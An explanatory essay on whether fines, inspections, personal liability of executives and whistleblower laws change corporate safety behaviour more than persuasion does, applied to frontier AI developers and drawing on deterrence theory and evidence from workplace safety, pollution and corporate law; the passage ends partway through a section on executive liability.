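# Do Fines, Liability and Whistleblower Laws Change Corporate Behaviour on AI Safety More Than Persuasion Does?

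## What are fines, liability, whistleblower laws and persuasion each meant to do?

Governments can influence how a company handles danger by fining it, holding its executives and directors personally liable, or protecting and rewarding employees who report what happens inside it. They can also try to persuade the company without using the law, through promises, publicity and appeals to conscience. Regulators have tried all of these on mines, chemical plants, banks and nursing homes, and governments are now choosing among them for artificial intelligence. Whether legal measures change AI companies' safety practices more than persuasion does is partly a question about motives and partly one about measurement. Scholars of regulation were debating both long before AI companies existed.

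Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The conduct at issue here is how thoroughly they test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, before releasing it, and how much they spend on security, which includes both preventing theft of the model and keeping the model's own actions within bounds. It also includes whether they report accidents to the authorities and whether they delay a model that does badly in testing. A delay may cost a developer a great deal if competitors go on selling their models. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document describing which AI risks they test for and what they will do at stated thresholds.

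Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the emerging American rules, says the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards while several states legislate. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release and create a means of shutting down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

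### How each instrument is supposed to work

A fine, or civil penalty, is money that a company must pay to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. It is meant to make companies obey the rule for fear of the penalty. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes specific deterrence, where a penalised firm improves because the first punishment hurt, from general deterrence, where other firms behave to avoid the same treatment. Bad publicity can add to both kinds of deterrence.

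When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the loss. The manager who decided to skip a test may already have collected a bonus for the early launch and left. Personal liability makes an individual executive or director legally responsible, separately from the company, so that the person who made the decision bears some of the loss.

Whistleblower laws are meant to expose breaches that outsiders often cannot see. Anti-retaliation protection makes reporting less risky by forbidding employers to punish employees for it and giving employees a remedy if they are punished anyway. A whistleblower award pays the person who reports, usually with a share of the money the state recovers, so that people have a reason to come forward even when their career will suffer.

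Persuasion covers attempts to change conduct without legal force, such as moral appeals, pledges, open letters, press coverage and boycotts. For example, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* in September 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. The commitment is voluntary, and no authority can enforce it as such. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions open. Wheeler takes the opposite view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, as does Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, who commented on a non-binding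 international declaration in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* He did not object to the declaration's content, but said that without regulators to follow up, such statements "will never work".

A company may keep a voluntary promise partly because it expects binding rules if the promise fails. The voluntary scheme can then look like a success for persuasion alone, even though the threat of regulation also influenced the company.

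### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard account of why penalties work comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person breaks a rule when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. He thought no special theory of criminal character was needed, because offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

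For a company that cares only about average profit, the condition is short. Let B be the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance that the authorities catch the company, and F its loss if they do. With probability p the company ends up with B − F, and with probability 1 − p it keeps the whole of B. The average is p(B − F) + (1 − p)B, which reduces to B − pF. Breaking the rule therefore pays when

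B > p × F

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a round of safety tests and launching early, and that p is 5%. F must reach $200 million before the breach stops being profitable. With a fine of $50 million, five times the gain, the company would still come out $7.5 million ahead on average. If insiders' reports raise p to 20%, a loss of $50 million is enough. The economic case for whistleblower laws as a complement to fines is that they can raise p.

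Catching offenders costs money because it takes police, courts and lawyers, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. For a risk-neutral offender, raising the chance of being fined by a tenth has the same effect as raising the fine by a tenth. Someone who dislikes risk reacts more to the size of the fine, and someone who enjoys risk reacts more to the chance of being fined. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act and found them equally sensitive to both, as risk-neutral offenders would be, though the managers had nothing at stake in their answers.

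Rare, enormous penalties also have practical limits. A company cannot pay more than it has. Officials also hesitate to use a sanction that looks out of proportion, so the probability of punishment (Becker's p) falls as the penalty (F) rises. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) illustrates this with agencies whose only real power is to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that the agency can hardly ever do it, and the broadcasters know this.

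In practice, both numbers tend to be low. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face little risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. If the formula fully explained corporate behaviour, law-breaking should be almost universal, but it isn't.

### Duty, reputation and the enforcement pyramid

The rival account explains this extra compliance by saying that managers accept the rule or value the firm's good name. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on years of interviews and observation by Braithwaite, a criminologist, who accompanied nursing home inspectors in places where the authorities never prosecuted. For-profit homes still often agreed to expensive improvements. Their managers said they did so because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Executives of large corporations that had been through scandals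 said they cared deeply about reputation, even where the bad press had done no serious damage to profits.

Evidence from other industries is mixed, and executives may not tell researchers their real motives. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers at 34 American chemical and electroplating companies. Of the electroplaters, which were mostly small firms, 90% thought the threat of fines and jail was a powerful motivator for their industry. Large chemical companies worried much less about penalties and often did more than the law required, to manage risk and to protect their "social license", the public's willingness to put up with them. Almost half of all respondents also gave moral reasons.

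Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested whether news of penalties reaches other firms. They chose eight penalties announced by the US Environmental Protection Agency and telephoned 233 firms in the same industries. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, though 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said that hearing of such cases had led them to act on their own compliance. The researchers concluded that most of these firms were already complying, so the news served less as a threat than as a reminder to check their routines and a reassurance that rivals who cheated would be punished. In a survey by Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, only 14% of companies said that over three years they had made changes after hearing of penalties against others, compared with 38%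 after hearing of inspections and 33% after hearing of the agency's technical help. Both surveys rely on firms' own accounts of what influenced them.

The reassurance finding blurs the contrast between penalties and persuasion. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the authorities dealt with the 5%. These figures are an administrator's impressions, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But if he was roughly right, penalties do most of their good by keeping firms that are never penalised willing to comply.

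Ayres and Braithwaite propose a strategy they call responsive regulation. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, civil penalties, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence, and finally revocation. They draw the sequence as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, because most cases should end there. Part of the reasoning comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, a good strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first, retaliates against cheating, and forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again.

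The reasoning is also psychological. A regulator who treats conscientious managers as crooks insults them, and they stop volunteering effort. Trade associations start to share methods of legal resistance. Inspectors also learn less. Braithwaite watched coal mine safety directors take a friendly inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. Inspectors who came across as police got little of this information. The directors also had a selfish motive, since cooperating made their own punishment less likely, but that motive disappears if the agency never punishes anyone.

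So the theory doesn't support persuasion alone. Braithwaite writes in *responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, that signalling a capacity to escalate motivates cooperation at the base. In one of the cases that Thornton and colleagues used, a Denver electroplating firm that saw no such signal kept discharging zinc, cadmium and other metals into the city's sewers through 56 warnings over ten years. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that trying persuasion first will also fail with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator meets only once. They also concede that fines will not stop a firm too stubborn to respond to costs, so the state needs powers to close such a firm down. They apply the same logic to whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and progressively stricter public rules above it. The federal approach to frontier AI has a base but, so far, no statute specific to frontier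 AI above it. The state laws supply some of the missing layers.

### What counts as success, and why comparisons mislead

People who say a measure "worked" may mean three different things. Paper compliance means producing the required documents without changing the practice that causes harm. For example, a developer might publish a safety framework and then launch on the planned date whatever the tests show. Changed practice means the developer ran tests it would otherwise have skipped, tightened its security, or held back a model. Reduced harm means fewer or less serious accidents, thefts and misuses, which more testing will not achieve if the testers look for the wrong danger.

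Penalties carry a particular risk of producing compliance only on paper. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a game of cat and mouse in which firms exploit loopholes, the state writes ever more specific rules to close them, and inspectors concentrate on simple, visible violations instead of the underlying problem. Promises carry the same risk, since publishing one takes little effort.

The effects of these measures are hard to quantify. Simpson and colleagues point out that the United States has no national database of corporate crime and no systematic way to estimate how much stays hidden. Researchers mostly count the violations that officials record, and enforcement changes how many get recorded. Suppose stricter inspection cuts real violations from 100 to 80 but raises the share that inspectors detect from 10% to 20%. Recorded violations rise from 10 to 16, so the policy appears to have failed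 even though it reduced violations. A policy can also appear to work when it doesn't. If a new fine for accidents leaves their number at 100 but frightens firms into reporting 30 of them instead of 50, reported accidents fall by 40% with no real improvement. Violators can also tamper with monitoring. The survey by Thornton and colleagues includes a manager at a Californian wastewater plant who admitted to doing this and to letting water bypass a treatment stage.

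Selection effects can also mislead. These are apparent effects that arise because firms in a scheme already differed from those outside it. If careful companies sign a safety pledge and careless ones don't, the signatories will have better records even if the pledge changed nothing. Regulators tend to inspect the worst firms, so inspected firms can look worse than the rest even if the inspections helped. And if an inspection follows an unusually bad year, the firm would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

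Researchers can test whether a measure changes corporate conduct by comparing firms that were alike to begin with. If an agency chooses at random which firms to inspect, the inspected and uninspected firms differ at the start only by chance. Where nobody will agree to random selection, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event or rule that treats similar firms differently for reasons unrelated to their conduct. For instance, a law that applies only to firms with 50 or more employees lets researchers compare firms just above the threshold with those just below it, provided that firms have not stayed small to avoid the law. The choice of method affects the answer. In their review of 265 studies of corporate crime, Simpson and colleagues found that the less rigorous designs, those without experiments or without statistical controls, were the ones associated with an effect.

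Even choosing which firms to inspect by lottery does not fix unreliable records, so the best studies also use a measure of harm that neither the firm nor the inspector controls, such as hospital admissions. A lottery-based study can also understate the deterrent effect of enforcement, because uninspected firms may hear about the penalties and improve too, which shrinks the gap between the two groups.

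## Do inspections and fines reduce harm?

The widest search of the research on this question found little evidence that penalties work. Simpson and colleagues carried it out for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They collected English-language studies published before 2012 that compared corporate law-breaking with and without some legal measure. Nearly half of the results they extracted concerned environmental offences, about 30% financial offences such as price-fixing, and only 7% workplace safety. Some studies measured emissions or injuries, others counted convictions or citations, and others relied on people's answers about whether they would break a rule in a hypothetical situation.

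The reviewers grouped the studies by type of measure and calculated an average effect where they had enough data. Sixteen of the 25 averages pointed towards less offending, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. The table gives the averages for studies that compared different companies at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending, and a 95% confidence interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

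| Legal measure | How the studies compared companies | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.021 | −0.00 to 0.04 |
| Fines, prosecutions and other punishment | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Fines, prosecutions and other punishment | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
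| Inspections and other regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several measures combined | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The differences between groups are in standard deviations, a measure of how much companies ordinarily vary. A correlation of 0.083 means that differences in punishment account for less than 1% of the differences in offending. We can conclude almost nothing from the five group comparisons of punishment, because their interval runs from a large increase in offending to a larger decrease. Of the four significant averages, two were for regulatory policy, which here means inspections and the staff and budgets agencies have for them, and two were for combinations of measures, so none was for fines or laws alone.

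CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, rates corporate crime deterrence "Ineffective" on the basis of this review, which goes further than the data allow. For regulatory policy, the site cites the 18 correlational studies but leaves out the eight group comparisons, whose average effect was large and significant. The mistake is easy to make because the review's conclusions say that regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies, which contradicts its own results. The site also applies the rating to individual offenders, although it analysed only the results for companies. The ten studies of fines detected no effect, but they don't rule out a modest, useful one, because their interval reaches a correlation of 0.18.

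The quality of the studies is a more serious problem for anyone who expects fines to work. Studies without experiments or statistical controls found stronger effects. Simpson and colleagues also found that older studies reported more deterrence than newer ones in seven of the eight groups where they could check, and they suspect the older work was less careful. Journals' preference for striking results can't explain the small averages, because unpublished studies reported stronger deterrence than published ones in seven of nine groups.

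Two years later the same team published a narrower meta-analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result depended on the type of study. Combined measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The researchers recommended regular inspections with a cooperative or educational component, and thought a mixture of interventions would do the most good.

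This agrees with Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but it is weaker support than it seems. In the 2014 review, the combined category contained studies that merged several measures into one score, for example by adding together managers' estimates of how likely prosecution and inspection were. Such studies can't show whether a regulator who adds advice and warnings to fines gets better results than one who only fines. A score built from several questions also measures fear of getting caught more reliably than a single question does, and better measurement alone would strengthen the correlation.

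Braithwaite replied in the same journal with *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). He called the team's conclusions credible within the limits of the data and singled out inspections as particularly important. He is not a neutral judge, having spent decades arguing for mixed strategies, though he conceded that the results don't establish which mixture works. He objected to focusing on counts of corporate crimes. Governments care about safety violations mainly because they lead to deaths and injuries, so he thought researchers should measure deaths and injuries directly. He pointed out that studies outside the meta-analysis link inspections with fewer injuries and accidents.

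### Workplace inspections and injuries

Harm is easier to measure in workplace safety because employers, insurers and governments all count injuries. But researchers also face a severe selection effect, because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a programme that sends inspectors to the most dangerous workplaces outside construction. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, these workplaces have injury rates two to four times the national average.

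California's safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for inspection but not chosen, and compared how the two groups changed over time. Levine (2012) told a US congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The team found no damage to sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or the firms' survival. With about 800 workplaces, the estimates are imprecise, but the design is much stronger than that of most studies available to the corporate-crime reviewers.

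Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled 12 studies, including the Californian one, in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* and found a larger average effect. Injury risk was 25% lower in inspected workplaces than in uninspected ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 43%.

The studies agree even less than that range suggests. The researchers report an I² of 99.28%, meaning that nearly all the variation between studies reflects real differences in their results rather than chance. The 12 studies covered American coal mines in the 1970s, safety reviews of trucking companies and Italian factories inspected after an accident, among others, so an average across them can't predict what any one programme will achieve. Some of the improvement in the Italian factories was probably recovery from a bad year. Schubert and colleagues did not assess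 the risk of bias in the newer studies, and they warn that the pooled figures should be interpreted cautiously.

Pooling only the two most recent studies gives a reduction of 11%, with an interval from 4% to 17%. Schubert and colleagues also cite *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg and colleagues, 2022), which found that enforcement lowered the odds of an accident by 5% when researchers followed workplaces for at least three years. Together with the 9% from the Californian lottery, these estimates make a reduction of about a tenth a better guess than a quarter.

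Inspections may also take years to reduce injuries. Mischke and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term. The long-term result of this Cochrane health review comes from two studies without random selection, which found 23% fewer injuries and accidents after more than three years, according to the review's plain-language summary. The summary also mentions workers who doubted that inspections achieve much, because inspectors come rarely and employers can mislead them by fixing violations temporarily.

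### Does the penalty matter, or only the visit?

During an inspection, the inspector points out hazards and may order repairs, issue a citation (a formal finding that the employer broke a rule) or impose a fine. Any of these might change what a manager does. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, has twice reviewed whether the penalty makes a difference. Its second review, *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016), assessed 43 studies and found strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or penalty reduce injuries.

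There is moderate evidence that inspections without a penalty have no effect on injuries, though summaries of the same review disagree about its strength. The Institute for Work & Health's own account describes it as "moderate evidence". *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety*, a summary from Washington State's labour department, also grades it as moderate and notes exceptions in particular contexts. An announcement that AWCBC, the association of Canadian workers' compensation boards, passed on to its readers describes the evidence as strong. But the review's abstract reports strong evidence for only three of nine groups of findings, and Washington State's list of those three does not include the finding on penalty-free inspections.

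Even moderate evidence here is easy to over-read, because injuries could fall more after inspections that lead to fines than after those that don't, even if the fines had no effect. An inspector who finds nothing wrong issues no fine, and that workplace has little to improve. A workplace that is fined had a hazard to remove, and it may also have just had an unusually bad year. The Californian study doesn't settle the matter, because the lottery decided only which workplaces were inspected, while penalties depended on what happened during the inspection.

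Mischke and colleagues applied stricter standards and judged the effect of fines uncertain. They rated the overall evidence on enforcement low to very low in quality. Much of their disagreement with Tompa and colleagues comes from method. The Cochrane grading they used treats studies without random assignment as weak evidence from the start, while Tompa's team gave more credit when several good studies agreed. The two teams also included different studies.

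Penalty size appears to matter in some studies. Schubert and colleagues cite research in which only high penalties improved compliance, and other work in which inspections had more effect when they led to orders. But they also describe an American study of workplace deaths in which states with more inspections and advisory visits had lower death rates, while states with higher average penalties did not. They caution against general conclusions about fines and orders, since inspectors may need these only for companies that ignore the letter sent after an inspection.

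If penalties do work, the expected penalty can't be the whole reason. Suppose a factory faces a 1-in-50 chance of inspection each year and a $10,000 fine for an unguarded machine. The expected penalty is $200 a year, and no manager who considered only that would pay $5,000 for a guard. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) discuss a different mechanism, in which a citation makes managers focus more on safety in general, and having to pay a fine makes them focus on it even more. If so, an inspection could even reduce injuries from hazards that no OSHA standard covers. This mechanism would also explain another finding by Tompa and colleagues, again supported by moderate evidence, that the first inspection improves compliance most and later ones add much less. Another possible explanation for that finding is that employers fix the cheapest and most obvious problems first.

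There is less evidence that advice works without enforcement. Tompa and colleagues found no evidence that consultations alone had an effect, though Tompa thought the programmes in these studies might have been too limited to show one. Consultations work better alongside inspections. In two further studies that Schubert and colleagues cite, employers were more likely to introduce safety measures when a session with managers followed the inspector's visit.

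### Does a fine change companies that did not pay it?

Inspectors can visit only a small fraction of workplaces, so much depends on general deterrence, meaning whether the threat of penalties changes the behaviour of employers who haven't been penalised. The evidence for this is poor in workplace safety. The Institute for Work & Health's first review, published in 2007, found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of them does. The second review had similar findings. Tompa suggested that general deterrence might improve if employers knew more about what violations cost, or if regulators published the names of violators.

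The effect of an inspection may not spread within a company. Schubert and colleagues cite a study of OSHA data in which an inspection at one site did not necessarily improve safety at the company's other sites. They cite another study in which companies that had violated the rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Part of the improvement in the first state may therefore have come from shifting attention or risk between states.

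Research on water pollution reached a very different result. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, estimated that one additional fine on an American pulp and paper mill cut the violation rate among mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on other mills as on the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect on compliance.

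Self-reporting helps explain the contrast with workplace safety. A mill with a discharge permit has to report its own discharges regularly, so the regulator already knows about most violations, but the mill's manager doesn't know whether the state will act on them. A fine on a nearby mill is evidence that it will. A small employer that has never met an inspector learns much less from another firm's fine, because its own chance of an inspection remains tiny. Self-reporting is also a weakness in the evidence, since the researchers measured violations from data that the mills supplied.

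An effect this strong on other mills would barely show up in a study that compared fined firms with unfined ones. Suppose ten mills each commit ten violations a year. The state fines one, which drops to three, and the other nine see this and drop to four each. Total violations fall from 100 to 39, but the fined mill commits only one fewer than each of the others.

### Why the two bodies of evidence disagree

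Simpson and colleagues averaged studies of many offences and found little deterrent effect, while the workplace researchers concentrated on injuries and found a modest benefit. Both can be right, partly because they measured different things. Many of the corporate-crime studies relied on official records of violations, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may be less able to reveal deterrence. Studies based on self-reports generally showed more deterrence. This is consistent with official records hiding a real effect, but doesn't prove it, because people also misreport their own conduct.

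Across companies, stricter regulatory policy was associated with less financial crime but significantly more environmental crime. Simpson and colleagues suggested that heavy regulation might provoke defiance past some tipping point, but stressed that this was conjecture. A simpler possibility is reverse causation, since inspectors may visit polluters more often because they pollute. The better workplace studies reduce this problem.

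Corporate-crime and workplace studies also differ in what they count as a penalty. Some corporate-crime studies measured how likely managers thought prosecution was, or compared places with different laws. The workplace studies with the clearest results looked at cases where an inspector visited a particular site, found a problem and imposed a penalty. Even if such visits work, a heavy maximum fine in a statute may have little effect by itself.

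In Becker's terms, the evidence is somewhat better for raising the probability of getting caught than for raising the fine. In the corporate-crime review, regulatory policy had statistically significant average effects but punishment alone did not, and the study of workplace deaths favoured inspections over larger penalties. This comparison is far from conclusive, because inspections lead to penalties and the fines in these studies may have been too small to show the effect of a large one.

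Governments have often let the probability of detecting violations fall. Schubert and colleagues report that inspections by Germany's state labour inspectorates dropped from 624,014 in 1991 to 133,564 in 2023. If the number of workplaces and the inspectors' ability to spot violations had stayed the same, fines would have had to rise almost fivefold to keep the expected penalty unchanged. The calculation also assumes that employers are risk-neutral and would notice the change, but many would not notice it.

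### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

These findings would mean much less if employers responded to inspections by hiding injuries. Employers have a motive to do so, particularly when the regulator uses injury rates to decide whom to inspect, because leaving injuries off the record may then spare them a visit. OSHA's targeting programme offers some protection because, according to Schubert and colleagues, it also selects from workplaces that reported low rates and workplaces that did not respond.

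The Californian figures allow a rough check on whether inspected employers simply stopped reporting minor injuries. If similar uninspected workplaces had 100 injuries costing $1,000 each, the inspected workplaces, with 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs, would have 91 injuries costing $74,000 in total, or about $813 each. If employers had merely stopped reporting cuts and bruises, the average cost per injury would have risen, because the injuries still on record would have been more serious. The average fell, so hidden minor injuries are unlikely to explain the whole result. This check can't rule out pressure on badly hurt workers to claim less, and a few very expensive claims can change the cost figure a lot in a sample of this size.

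Deaths are much harder to conceal than injuries, so the American study that linked inspections and advisory visits with fewer workplace deaths carries extra weight, even though it compared states and did not assign inspections at random. Schubert and colleagues found no study that measured whether inspections prevent occupational disease, and Mischke and colleagues found none that used exposure to chemicals or other physical hazards as an outcome. This gap matters because an employer could pass every inspection of its ladders and machine guards while its workers breathed something that would make them ill twenty years later.

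Reporting can also distort the results in the opposite direction. An inspector who examines a company's records, or tells workers about their right to compensation, may uncover injuries that would otherwise go unreported. Schubert and colleagues describe research in which compensation claims rose at construction companies in the first year after an inspection and did not change in manufacturing. Claims fell only in transport, in the second year and after more than one visit. They attribute these mixed results mainly to back and joint disorders, which develop too slowly for an inspection to prevent within a year or two. But more complete reporting could also have produced the rise in construction claims, and claims data alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

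## Does personal liability make executives and directors more careful?

A fine on a company may cost the person who made the decision almost nothing. Suppose a vice-president owns 0.01% of the shares and will receive a $500,000 bonus for launching a product on time. If she skips a safety test to meet the deadline and the company is fined $50 million, her share of the loss is $5,000. She comes out ahead even if the authorities are certain to find out. California's SB 53 also penalises the developer rather than its managers. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. A year later, the company settled a criminal charge over the aircraft.

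Personal liability can close this gap only if the consequences fall on the executive. Companies usually promise to reimburse directors and officers for legal expenses, and they buy insurance for settlements they can't reimburse. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate fraud, but usually only after a court has established it, and most suits settle before then. So executives often have more to fear from the lawsuit itself than from the final bill. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou argue in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (2021) that suits can deter executives without succeeding, because they drag on for years, cause anxiety and damage careers.

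### The legal routes to an individual

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to ten years in prison, or twenty if they do so wilfully. The duty does not extend to physical safety. Its effect is hard to isolate because it began for almost all listed companies at once, leaving researchers no obvious comparison group.

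American food and drug law goes further, because the responsible corporate officer doctrine lets a court convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation and didn't, even if the executive didn't know about it. In the leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a supermarket chain was convicted over rodents in a warehouse and fined $250. Courts can also jail executives. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

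Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf for losses they caused the company. Any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has recognised a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them, and must respond to its warnings. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness. Lawyers at Selendy Gay argue in *Caremark 2.0 Lends Shareholders Agency Against Polluters* (2024) that later decisions have made liability far more plausible, particularly for toxic spills and air pollution.

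One of those decisions was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Directors can respond by creating a committee, as the White House accord of September 2026 also asks AI companies to do, but a committee can also exist without changing how the company behaves.

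The duty of oversight protects workers and customers only indirectly, because directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders need a loss to sue over, and that loss is often a fine. Shen and colleagues report that after an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued directors and officers, including the chief compliance officer, over the fines and the lost income from the mine. Weak safety penalties therefore weaken this form of personal liability.

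### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain lets regulators pursue individuals directly. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to connect bank failures with particular people, so since 2016 every bank has had to record what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager, provided they show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

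The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, and most of the firms it surveyed said that behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group. Clearer responsibilities may well have made managers more careful, but a survey can't separate that effect from better record-keeping.

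Regulators have penalised very few individuals under these rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. The small number of cases could equally mean that the regime deters misconduct or that misconduct is hard to prove under it. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's administrative burden.

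### What happened when Nevada protected its directors

American state law allows better comparisons, because companies that compete in the same markets can be subject to different states' corporate laws. In 2001 Nevada removed directors' and officers' personal liability for damages unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Supporters presented the change as compensation for higher incorporation fees, according to Delaware Lawyer (2024). That helps researchers, because the reason for the law had little to do with how Nevada companies were behaving.

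Nevada's Supreme Court has held that even gross negligence is not enough to make a director personally liable, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2020) reported. A plaintiff must prove that the director knew the conduct was wrongful, so a director who recklessly ignored a warning can avoid liability.

*Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) compared how Nevada companies and companies elsewhere changed after 2001. Nevada companies lost value and performed worse. Their chief executives' pay depended less on results, and they more often had to correct errors in their published accounts. All of these changes would be expected if managers became less careful.

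Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disputes the result. The earlier study used only 132 companies, and about two-thirds of the Nevada companies in Eldar's own sample had already exempted their managers from liability through their charters, so the law changed little for them. When he repeated the analysis with added companies that had moved into or out of Nevada, the loss of value was trivial and no longer statistically significant. His objection about charters is less damaging than it looks, because if the law affected only a third of the companies, the average would understate its effect on that third. But the earlier study's sensitivity to a few dozen extra companies is a real weakness.

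Another problem is that companies choose where to incorporate, so those that choose a state with lax law may already differ from the rest. *What Happens in Nevada?* (Barzuza and Smith, 2014) found that Nevada companies were 30–40% more likely than others to have to restate their financial results. The researchers think that lax law attracts companies prone to such errors. To test whether it also causes the errors, they used the location of a company's headquarters, which influences where it incorporates but, they assume, does not otherwise affect its accounting. They found some evidence of a causal effect, which was statistically significant in at least one version of the analysis.

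A second Nevada law, effective from October 2017, made directors' decisions harder to challenge and directed courts not to adopt Delaware's standards. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, followed 151 Nevada companies and 3,041 others from 2015 to 2019, excluding any that moved into or out of Nevada. Compared with the others, the Nevada companies' ratio of market value to assets fell by about 4%. The fall was almost twice as large at big companies as at small ones, but most Nevada companies are small.

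The 2017 law also stated that directors need not put shareholders first and may consider employees, customers and the wider community. The study therefore can't separate the effect of weaker liability from the effect of changing what directors are supposed to pursue. Bennett and colleagues found that companies' environmental and social ratings got worse, whereas they should have improved if managers had been neglecting safety only because shareholders demanded profit. These ratings are not counts of injuries or spills.

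### Injuries and recalls

Most research on personal liability measures company accounts, share prices or trading. Far fewer studies look at physical danger, and the most useful of them concerns a Delaware ruling. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), a dispute over the failed sale of a financial company, the state's Supreme Court held that executives who don't sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties as directors. The ruling made many of the executives who manage risk from day to day easier to sue.

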